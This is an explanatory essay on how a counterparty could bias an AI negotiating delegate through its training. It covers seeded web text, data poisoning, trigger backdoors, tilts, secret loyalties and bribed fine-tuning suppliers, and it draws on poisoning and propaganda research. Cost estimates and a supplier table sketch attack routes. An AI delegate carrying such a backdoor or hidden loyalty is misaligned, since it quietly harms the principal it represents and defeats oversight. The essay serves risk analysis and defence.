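# Buying influence over an AI negotiating delegate through its training: seeded data, fine-tuning and backdoors

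## AI delegates, how they are trained, and what the other side wants

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates on behalf of a principal and may conclude the deal itself. The principal can be a person selling a bicycle, a firm, a state, or a community that shares a set of values. The other party to the negotiation, the counterparty, may well send a delegate too. Anyone who bargains through an agent runs the risk that the counterparty will influence that agent. AI delegates add an unusual version of this risk because their judgment comes from training on text, examples and ratings supplied by a great many outsiders. A counterparty could try to shape the delegate months before the talks begin, and the principal might never find out.

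Today's delegates run on large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. Developers have connected these models to tools such as email or payment systems. A researcher in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview from the British research agency ARIA, says agent negotiation is "now surprisingly feasible". A few years ago the models could barely keep track of a conversation, but now they can also carry out and enforce what they agree.

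Unlike an ordinary AI advisor, a delegate makes moves that nobody edits. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three, and each player had a private value for each color. In one game, an AI advisor proposed moves that the player could change. In another, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and in a third, a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto its moves. The same model powered all three. Groups with access to the delegate captured about 62% of the available gains, against 54% for groups in an earlier study who played without AI, though the difference is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Players still liked the advisor best, with 44% saying they would choose it for another game and 19% the delegate.

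In the advisor games, people sent the recommended offer unchanged only about 71% of the time, and Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to the absence of such changes. But if someone has biased the delegate's judgment, that bias also carries into the deal in full.

### Bargaining between values

Most negotiation concerns money and goods, but people can also engage in moral trade, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he gives up meat, and each of them thinks the world is better for it. Ord compares every possible arrangement with the default, which is what would happen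 without a trade. A party's "moral surplus" is how much better that party judges an arrangement to be than the default. Which of the acceptable arrangements they end up with depends on how they bargain. He sees trust as the main practical obstacle, because Victoria has to believe both that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, applies the idea to the very long-term future. Suppose most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Today such bargains fail because people don't trust each other and because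 the deals are hard to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to ease both problems, with "iron-clad contracts" and an enormous number of "superintelligence delegates" that have plenty of time to look for deals that benefit everyone.

They are far from sure that it would go well. Two parties that each want unlimited resources for a very particular use have little to offer each other. Threats worry them more. A party can commit to making the world worse by another's standards unless it gets concessions, and on many moral views, spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats would destroy most of the value of the future. This is all speculative, but it suggests that a rival community might want only a small change in the other side's delegate, such as a somewhat smaller claim on the galaxies or a somewhat greater readiness to give in to threats. There may be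 no second round of negotiation to correct the resulting deal.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a nearer version, in which automated negotiation finds complicated bargains in minutes. Each party has a system negotiating for it, and a trusted neutral system looks for agreements using confidential information from both. Each delegate has to question its principal until it understands well enough what the principal wants and would settle for. When the principal is a community of values, the delegate has to interpret much of this. A firm can check a price against an invoice, but a religious community would have a harder time checking whether its delegate gave the right weight to one doctrine over another, and a slight misreading in the counterparty's favor could pass for an honest mistake.

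### How a delegate is built, and who touches it

Developers begin with pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text gathered mostly from the web. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*(next fragment | everything before it) over a very large body of text. The model's expectations about what a used car should cost, or whether a certain company keeps its word, come from what people have published on the subject rather than from rules that someone entered.

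Many people can therefore influence the data used at this stage. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists its data sources in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a system card is the document a developer issues about a model's training, abilities and risks). They are material openly available online, datasets that may be public or private, and synthetic data, which other models produce. Anthropic also reports cleaning the data, for instance by removing duplicates. The people with potential influence include website authors, the maintainers and sellers of datasets, and whoever trained the models that generated the synthetic data. Customers can also influence the data, since Anthropic (2026) reports in its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 that it trained on users' conversations with the model.

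The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller, selected set of examples or ratings. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as the earlier training but different text, such as a buyer's message followed by the reply a skilled negotiator would send. Because the set is small, each example affects the model more than a web page does. Contractors and subject experts write many of these examples, and other models generate more. A second company may then fine-tune the finished model again. For example, a maker of purchasing software might train a general model on its own records of past negotiations. Here, "supplier" means any outside firm or person that provides training data, ratings, practice environments, base models or fine-tuning.

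Ratings enter training when people, or another model, compare two answers and mark the better one. Developers commonly fit a scoring model to these choices, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. They then train the main model to give answers that score higher. Alternatively, they put the model in a practice environment, such as a simulated negotiation, and reward it for the result. Raters, the people who write their guidelines, and the engineers who decide what the environment rewards all have influence at this stage. If a simulated sale gives the same score for a price of 75 as for a price of 80, that scoring won't teach the model to hold out for 80. Raters usually include some paid outsiders, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers.

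The principal contributes only at the end, by writing instructions that cover what to buy or sell, the limits, and the manner of negotiating. The company that sells the delegate as a product often adds its own instructions. All of these instructions are part of the text the model reads before it acts, and they don't change the weights. The principal can reread the instructions it wrote, but it can't review the weights that way, because they are billions of numbers and contain no clauses that a lawyer could strike out.

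### The bargaining range

Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and economists call that interval the bargaining range. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the two gains always add up to 40. At 80 they split it evenly. At 75 the buyer gains 25 and the seller 15, so the seller loses a quarter of what an even split would have given. The deal still looks acceptable to the seller's principal, because she knows the minimum was 60 but not that the buyer would have paid 100.

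A counterparty with influence over the seller's delegate would want gains of about this kind. A sale at 55 would immediately reveal the manipulation, and a collapse of the talks would earn the counterparty nothing. Information might be worth more to it than a price concession. A buyer who learns that the seller's floor is 60 can offer 61 and refuse to go higher, and if the seller gives in, the buyer saves 19 compared with an even split.

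The chance of anybody detecting the missing 5 depends on the number of deals. If honest delegates' prices for comparable goods scatter around 80 with a standard deviation of 10, an auditor who knew this would need roughly 30 deals for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 at the usual 5% significance level. A firm that buys office supplies may make that many deals within a week, but two communities dividing up galaxies make only one, which is too few to detect the shift reliably.

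Delegates built on different models can negotiate very different prices. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on sales of real products, from electronics to real estate. The seller's agent had an estimated wholesale cost as its floor, and the buyer's agent had a budget as its ceiling. When GPT-3.5, a weak model, was the buyer, the average discount from the retail price varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. Changing the buyer's model made less difference, shifting the discount by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Some agents even paid more than their budget or sold below cost. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones presumably make fewer such mistakes. Still, if honest models differ this much, a deliberate shift of a few percent could easily pass for ordinary variation.

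### Project Deal

The most direct evidence on whether principals notice a worse delegate comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each of them $100 to spend, and had Claude interview them about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each person's answers went into their agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack without human intervention.

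Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and participants exchanged the goods afterwards, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. In that run, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants learned which run was real, and how the runs differed, only after completing a survey about all four.

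The table shows the main comparisons between the two models. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more with Opus | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher with Opus | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed run and Haiku in the other (44 items) | $3.64 higher with Opus | 0.011 |
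| Effect of an Opus seller on price, all runs | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Effect of an Opus buyer on price, all runs | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher with Opus | 0.378 |
| Fairness of a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku | not given |

The mean price was $20.05, so having the weaker agent cost a seller or buyer about 12 or 13% of a typical price, which is proportionally about twice the drop from 80 to 75. The gap could be larger in individual cases. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku, acting for the same seller, sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimates over all runs may be somewhat high, because the completed deals were not assigned at random and Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities.

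The people who got the worse deals did not seem to notice. The fairness ratings are the most quoted evidence for this, but they may be the weakest. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with 4 in the middle. If its two ends stood for buyer and seller, Haiku's losses as a buyer and as a seller would pull the average in opposite directions and partly cancel. The rankings do not have this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the comparison could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus.

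Participants' instructions had little effect on their results. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not sell significantly more, and as buyers they did not pay less. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform. If the result holds elsewhere, it is bad news for principals, because their instructions are the only part of the delegate they control.

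Nobody had compromised or paid to influence any agent in Project Deal. Haiku cost its principals money because it bargained less well against everyone. The experiment therefore supports only one step in the case for worry, that a principal can lose an eighth of the price through its agent and still feel well served. It leaves open whether someone could train an agent to lose that much to a chosen party. The principals were also colleagues selling unwanted belongings who were not on their guard, and a purchasing department with last year's prices on file would check prices more carefully. Anthropic found the gap, but it could compare sales of the same goods across four copies of the market, while a real principal sees only one.

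### Before the talks and during them

A counterparty can gain by changing which delegates are on the market, without corrupting any of them. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, model two parties, Alice and Bob, who each choose a delegate from the models available, while a regulator sets the market's rules to make outcomes as fair as possible. In their example, Alice starts with a payoff of 0.49 and Bob with 0.50. Alice then releases a new model. Under the old rules she would use it, and the fairness score would fall from 1.00 to 0.976, so the regulator switches to new rules that score 0.99. Neither party uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

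Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect, though it involves no tampering with anyone's data. Using records of simulated games among 13 models, they compared outcomes before and after more than 50,000 hypothetical model releases. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other, and in some settings up to about three in ten of those cases followed the Poisoned Apple pattern. Letting the regulator ban one model raised that share from 25.0% to 40.6% in bargaining games with a fairness goal. They say they have not seen the effect in a deployed market. Still, their results suggest that the set of delegates on offer can change a principal's payoff even when every delegate is honest.

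Other methods work on the delegate while it is bargaining. *Project Deal* mentions prompt injection, in which somebody slips text in front of an agent that makes it do something its principal did not want. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a subtler case, in which AI shopping agents have fixed biases. The platform chooses how to arrange information, the sellers choose how to present their products, and both end up exploiting the same biases without coordinating. In principle, an investigator can find this kind of manipulation, because the text or layout is in what the delegate read. The counterparty also has to repeat the work in each negotiation.

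A counterparty that buys influence through training has it in place before the first message. It can then behave impeccably during the negotiation, and the transcript will look like an ordinary one with an outcome slightly in its favor. If many principals use the same underlying model, one purchase may reach all of them. But the counterparty has to act early, guess which model the principal will choose, and risk later training removing the effect.

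A counterparty can influence a delegate's training through the public text that models learn from or through the developer's suppliers. Placing material in training data to change the resulting model's behavior is called data poisoning. For pretraining data, this may require only the ability to publish where a crawler will look. To work through suppliers, the counterparty pays or compromises someone who writes the examples, gives the ratings, builds the practice environments or does the fine-tuning. Paying such a person resembles bribing a negotiator, except that the money goes to someone who trains the negotiator.

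By either route, the counterparty could try to implant a tilt, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. A tilt is a constant, general lean in the model's judgments toward a party or view. A seller's delegate with a tilt might settle near 75 with a certain company when it would otherwise have reached 80. A backdoor stays dormant until a particular cue, its trigger, appears. The delegate might get 80 from everyone, including anyone who tests it, but drop to 65 when a message contains the trigger. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed, deliberately implanted disposition to advance the interests of a particular party, the hidden beneficiary, by whatever means the situation offers. The delegate might then keep the price at 80 but accept delivery dates and an arbitration clause that favor the beneficiary.

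## Seeding the public text that models learn from

A manufacturer that wants every buyer's delegate to treat it as punctual and fairly priced could pay for a few hundred articles saying so and put them on the open web, where AI developers collect much of their training text. It wouldn't need an accomplice at the developer or have to break into anything. But most web pages never have such an effect. For the articles to work, a crawler has to copy them, the people who assemble the training data have to keep them, and the model has to learn something from them that changes how it negotiates.

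### From a web page to a model's weights

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and stores copies. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs a public archive of such copies that many developers train models on, especially those outside the leading companies. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl contains 2.20 billion pages, including 767.9 million addresses that earlier crawls had not visited, so pages new to the archive clearly do get in.

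*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), audits Common Crawl's archive for known propaganda. The largest find came from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites whose operators have used AI to help publish millions of propaganda items. In November 2024 the archive held 37 of the network's articles. A year later it held roughly 40,000 in English alone. But the English-language site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl archived them, and 40,000 pages amount to only about two in every 100,000 pages of a typical month's crawl.

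Other operations failed at this step because the crawler didn't capture their text. One example is Glassbridge, Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under new guises. Many of its web pages stay blank until the visitor's browser runs a script that fills in the text. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it saved the pages without their articles, and DFRLab found no article text in any of the copies it checked. The sites' builders apparently didn't notice the problem.

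The heaviest losses come next, when developers turn the archive into a training set by removing duplicates, spam and badly written text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. CulturaX contains 6.3 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read. Common Crawl held text from over 250 billion pages by February 2024. If a surviving page averages 500 tokens, CulturaX holds roughly 13 billion pages, or about one in twenty. Some of the missing pages were never considered, because CulturaX drew on only some of the crawls, and many others were presumably duplicates. Commercial developers select and filter their data differently, so a seeded page's chance of surviving could be higher or lower.

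A model may still retain little of a page that survives. DFRLab tested what Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base had absorbed by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. But the test recovered nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to Russia's Doppelgänger operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.

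DFRLab concludes that a page in the archive won't necessarily end up in the model. That is probably right, since Meta filters its data too. But the test can't distinguish a page that Meta discarded from one that the model learned from without memorizing. Models memorize only a small part of their training data, mostly text that occurs many times, and a model could pick up a general opinion from pages it can't recite. DFRLab also couldn't test the Pravda network this way, because most of the network's articles appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends. Its statement that these articles will "almost certainly" skew future models is therefore a forecast.

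The most relevant result for a commercial counterparty is that paid press releases, an ordinary form of corporate publicity, got into Llama where more elaborate operations had failed. Glassbridge's sites also carried these releases, which could be read without running a script. The model completed one, from a Chinese state television channel, nearly verbatim. When given the name of a company linked to the network, it also supplied the phone number and web address from the company's announcements.

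### State media and the lean of a model

A model that can recite a company's press release doesn't necessarily favor that company. The best evidence that public text can change a model's judgment comes from Waight and colleagues, who published six linked studies in *Nature* in May 2026. They examined governments that control the press, and they think the influence on AI models has so far been unintentional. But deliberate influence would work in much the same way.

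The researchers started with China because its Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print, and identical wording is easy to trace. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on such scripts, and 198,872 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared these with the nearly 190 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

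Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where other people had apparently copied the official wording. A developer that blocked every official Chinese site would still have trained on most of the matching documents.

This first study shows what one open dataset contains. To test whether commercial models had been trained on similar material, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Neither result shows whether the material affects the opinions that models express.

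Only the third study is an experiment on training itself. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, an older Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same period, or ordinary web documents. They then gave every version the same English fine-tuning and asked it 144 prompts about China. Another model judged whether its answers were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

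After training on just 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers also asked each version, "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary documents both answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democratic country. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

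Because the researchers controlled the training text, this is causal evidence that such text can bias a model. It doesn't establish that 6,400 web pages could do the same to a commercial model. The articles arrived in one block, unmixed with other text, near the end of training, and models tend to be influenced more by text that comes late in training. A developer would mix the articles with billions of other documents. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training. The 80% figure measures how often one answer was friendlier than another, not how much friendlier it was.

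The next two studies returned to commercial models and compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants read GPT-3.5's answers to 70 prompts about China, with each pair translated into a single language so that they couldn't tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With a model as judge, the gap was wider for larger models, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. Results were similar for questions that real users had asked.

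The researchers varied only the language of the question, so these comparisons establish that language changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese speakers who have never read a government script may also write more warmly about China than English speakers do, and the models would have learned from their writing too.

The last study is entirely correlational. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that most text in the language comes from one media system. The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its government when answering in its language instead of English. But countries with an unfree press differ from the others in many ways besides their media. The models in the paper are now old, but Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, reports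 the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of a certain kind of text, repeats its key ideas in consistent wording, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. They think the argument also applies to companies, interest groups and religious denominations.

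If they are right, some principals are much more exposed than others. A firm that buys steel faces little risk, because thousands of people with no common interest write about steel prices in English. A small religious community with its own language is more exposed. If a hostile government or a richer rival denomination has written most of the available text about the community's beliefs, the community's delegate may start out with the rival's idea of which doctrines it could give up. None of the six studies had a model negotiate, so how much this would harm the community is unknown.

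### Text that a chatbot only looks up

Much of the public argument about propaganda in chatbots concerns the web pages that many chatbots search for while they answer, rather than the pages they were trained on. A chatbot reads a fetched page only for that one reply, so the page's influence lasts only as long as the search engine keeps returning it. The user can often see the source, and the operator can block the site. When a model has learned from a page in training, it doesn't cite the page, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned.

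The best-known figure on the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, disputes NewsGuard's figure and the explanation for it. Its researchers object that NewsGuard did not release all its prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

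They ran their own test in April 2025 on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Each chatbot got 13 prompts in four separate sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the falsehood.

The two headline figures can't settle the dispute, because they rest on different prompts and different rules for what counts as repeating a claim. The breakdown by type of prompt is more informative. The chatbots cited Pravda in 14 of the 160 answers to the five prompts, out of 13, that came from NewsGuard. They cited it in 20 of the 160 answers to the researchers' own narrow prompts, which concerned details that hardly anyone except Pravda had written about. None of the 96 answers about three broad claims that reputable outlets had debunked cited Pravda.

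The researchers take this as evidence of "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information, and against the theory that Russia has groomed the models. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda would turn up across all kinds of prompts. That doesn't seem to follow, because seeded text would have its best chance where it has the least competition, and the researchers acknowledge that somebody can create a data void on purpose. The results do show that flooding the web achieves little on subjects that many other people write about.

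That is somewhat reassuring for a principal selling a common model of car, but many negotiations depend on questions about as obscure as those narrow prompts, such as whether a mid-sized parts supplier honors its warranties. The manufacturer's few hundred articles would face little competing text on such questions.

### Israel's contract with Clock Tower X

At least one government has openly paid for this kind of service. In September 2025 the online magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that Israel had hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, for $6 million. Most of the work was ordinary publicity aimed at young Americans, but the firm also agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The clause is public because US law requires agents of foreign governments to register and file their contracts.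 Parscale registered the firm on September 18, ten days after the date of the contract, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026).

The reported price has risen steeply since. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* gives an initial rate of $1.5 million a month, then a new contract for a $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising. In April 2026, Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* put Israel's payments at $9 million. A month later, *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) cited a new filing showing that the firm had received over $15 million. By July, a Drop Site News investigation, which appears on the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* page, had put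 the contract's value at $46.5 million.

None of these figures is the price of influencing a chatbot. Cleveland-Stout and Sweet traced $13 million of the money received by May to other firms and allies of Parscale, for work that included a mass texting campaign. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, also reports payments to conservative media and approaches to celebrities. The websites may have cost very little. A separate campaign gives a better idea of the price. Midlane's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) describes a new think tank that published more than 100 articles within a week as part of a $100,000 effort, which is less than $1,000 an article.

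There is little evidence that Israel got what it paid for. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using its material, but declined to provide data. When Axios put wording from one of the sites into a ChatGPT query, the answer cited none of the sites. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either.

Drop Site did find AI systems citing Parscale's sites, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026). When Drop Site's reporters asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, it answered yes and listed one of the sites as its first source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the network. When the reporters asked about another of the sites, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned that it belonged to an Israeli campaign,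 while Perplexity and Copilot did not.

All of these tests concern pages that a chatbot looked up. Scott Stouffer, who founded the search company working on the project, likewise told Axios that the aim was to make systems "more likely to retrieve" the client's information. The evidence on training is that Common Crawl began archiving the sites early in 2026. Filtering can still remove an archived page before training, as may have happened to the Doppelgänger pages. Nobody has shown that training on Clock Tower X's material changed a model's answers, although Drop Site's headline says that the campaign is working. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) cites a *Time* report of frustration in Jerusalem with the campaign as a whole.

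### Why a fixed number of documents matters

A small campaign's chance of influencing a model with an enormous training set depends on how the amount of text it must plant grows with the size of that set. By 2023, Carlini and colleagues had concluded that outsiders could feasibly tamper with the web data that models train on. Researchers at the time usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are safer, because 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than anyone could plausibly plant.

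The assumption was wrong for at least some attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a simple backdoor whose trigger would make the model produce gibberish.

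They measured success by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the fragments the model wrote. Roughly, it is the number of equally likely options each fragment was chosen from, so it is low for sensible prose and high for nonsense. An attack counted as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

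The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no difference. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. For a dataset as big as CulturaX, 0.1% would be 3.75 million documents.

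If the number of documents needed stays fixed as training sets grow, the attacker has no more work to do but more places to plant text. The attacker would still have to publish more than 250 pages, because that number counts only documents that reach the training set. If only one page in twenty survives, as in the rough calculation for CulturaX, the attacker would need to publish about 5,000, far fewer than the Pravda network has already placed in Common Crawl.

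People have still read too much into the number. DFRLab cites it as enough to compromise the answers of "highly capable models", but 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The Llama model in DFRLab's own audit has 405 billion. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. A commercial model goes through a lot of further training before anyone uses it as a delegate.

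The more basic problem is that gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a model to produce on cue, because any nonsense will do and the model doesn't have to understand the situation. A delegate that quietly gives up 5 on the price has to recognize that it is selling, notice who is buying, and concede an amount that looks reasonable, while otherwise bargaining as well as before. The switch to German shows that a fixed number of documents can also teach something more orderly than gibberish, but switching languages is still a single, uniform change that requires no judgment about the conversation.

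There is also reason to doubt that a fixed count would apply to a general tilt at all. A trigger practically never occurs elsewhere, so the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence about what follows it, whereas a tilt has to compete with everything else written on the subject. For any given opening words, the average of −log *p* is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text. If 250 seeded pages exaggerate the value of a popular car and 100,000 honest pages don't, the seeded pages make up about a quarter of one percent of the evidence. If only 50 other pages mention a certain parts supplier, 250 seeded pages about it make up five sixths of the evidence.

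These fractions are only a guide, because real models generalize across subjects rather than simply counting pages. But they fit the other evidence fairly well. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, Llama 2's training data contained almost no Chinese text to compete with the scripted articles, and the chatbots that cited Pravda did so on subjects that few others had covered. When someone is trying to tilt a model's answers, the number of seeded pages probably matters less than how much others have written on the subject.

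### What a counterparty would get for its money

Cost is unlikely to stop a buyer. At the price of the articles Midlane describes, 250 would cost at most $250,000 and 5,000 at most $5 million. A large procurement contract or a treaty could justify either expense, and a buyer who used AI-written text without an agency would presumably pay much less.

It would also be hard to prove that the counterparty had done anything wrong. Marketing departments routinely publish articles about their company's reliability, and a manufacturer that did so could truthfully say that it wanted customers to read them. Clock Tower X had to label its sites because it works for a foreign state, but a company writing about itself has no similar disclosure to make. Investigators could look for the text, since it has to be public for a crawler to find it, but they would still have to distinguish an attempt to influence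 delegates from ordinary self-praise.

A counterparty that seeds public text can't control whether a developer keeps its pages. It has to publish them before the developer collects training data, perhaps a year or more before the negotiation, or wait for the next model. It can question the finished model to see whether the answers have improved, but it can't easily tell whether its own pages were the reason. Parscale's team, which was selling this service, offered no figures.

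The effect also reaches every user of the model, which limits what is worth seeding. If a steel company got a widely used model to overvalue steel, buyers' delegates would accept higher prices from the company, but also from its competitors, who would have paid nothing for the seeding. The company's own delegate would overpay when buying steel. Seeding text about the company by name avoids this problem, because only the company gains if delegates treat it as reliable and stop insisting on penalty clauses.

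The shared effect could be an advantage for a community of values. If two communities negotiate through the same model, and one of them wrote most of the text about both that the model was trained on, the resulting bias may make that community's delegate more confident and the rival's more accommodating. The rival can respond by publishing too, if it finds out in time and can afford to.

Seeding public text suits a counterparty that wants a better reputation, or a more sympathetic reading of its position, on subjects where few others write. It is a very poor way to make a particular delegate drop from 80 to 65 on a particular day. The simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted are far less precise than that, and a counterparty with such a specific aim would do better to approach someone who directly chooses the delegate's training examples.

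## Paying or compromising the people who fine-tune a delegate

AI developers buy much of their fine-tuning material from outside firms. Each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on such firms, according to *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025), a white paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A maker of purchasing software can hire the same kind of firm to help build a delegate, or download a free model and pay a specialist to adapt it. A counterparty could offer money to any of these suppliers or break into their systems. The influence it gained would depend on the supplier's part in the work.

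### Who can change what

The table gives the usual division of labor, though companies differ and one firm may do several of these jobs.

| Supplier | What it can change | Who checks its work | What a payment or break-in would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of example dialogues | How the delegate opens, argues and concedes | The seller's own reviewers, then the customer's filters | Concessions for the model to imitate, perhaps only after a cue |
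| Raters | Which of two answers counts as better | Supervisors and other raters | A shift in close calls |
| Builders of practice environments | What the model practices and what earns a reward | The developer's engineers, who look mainly at whether the model improves | A general habit, such as settling early |
| Publishers of base models | Everything the model does before anyone adapts it | Outside users, who seldom see the training data | Hidden behavior in every delegate built on the model |
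| Firms that customize a model for a client | The final weights, and often the instructions | The client, if it tests the product | Influence over one known principal |
| Employees of any of these | Whatever their access covers | Colleagues and access controls | The same changes without the employer's knowledge |

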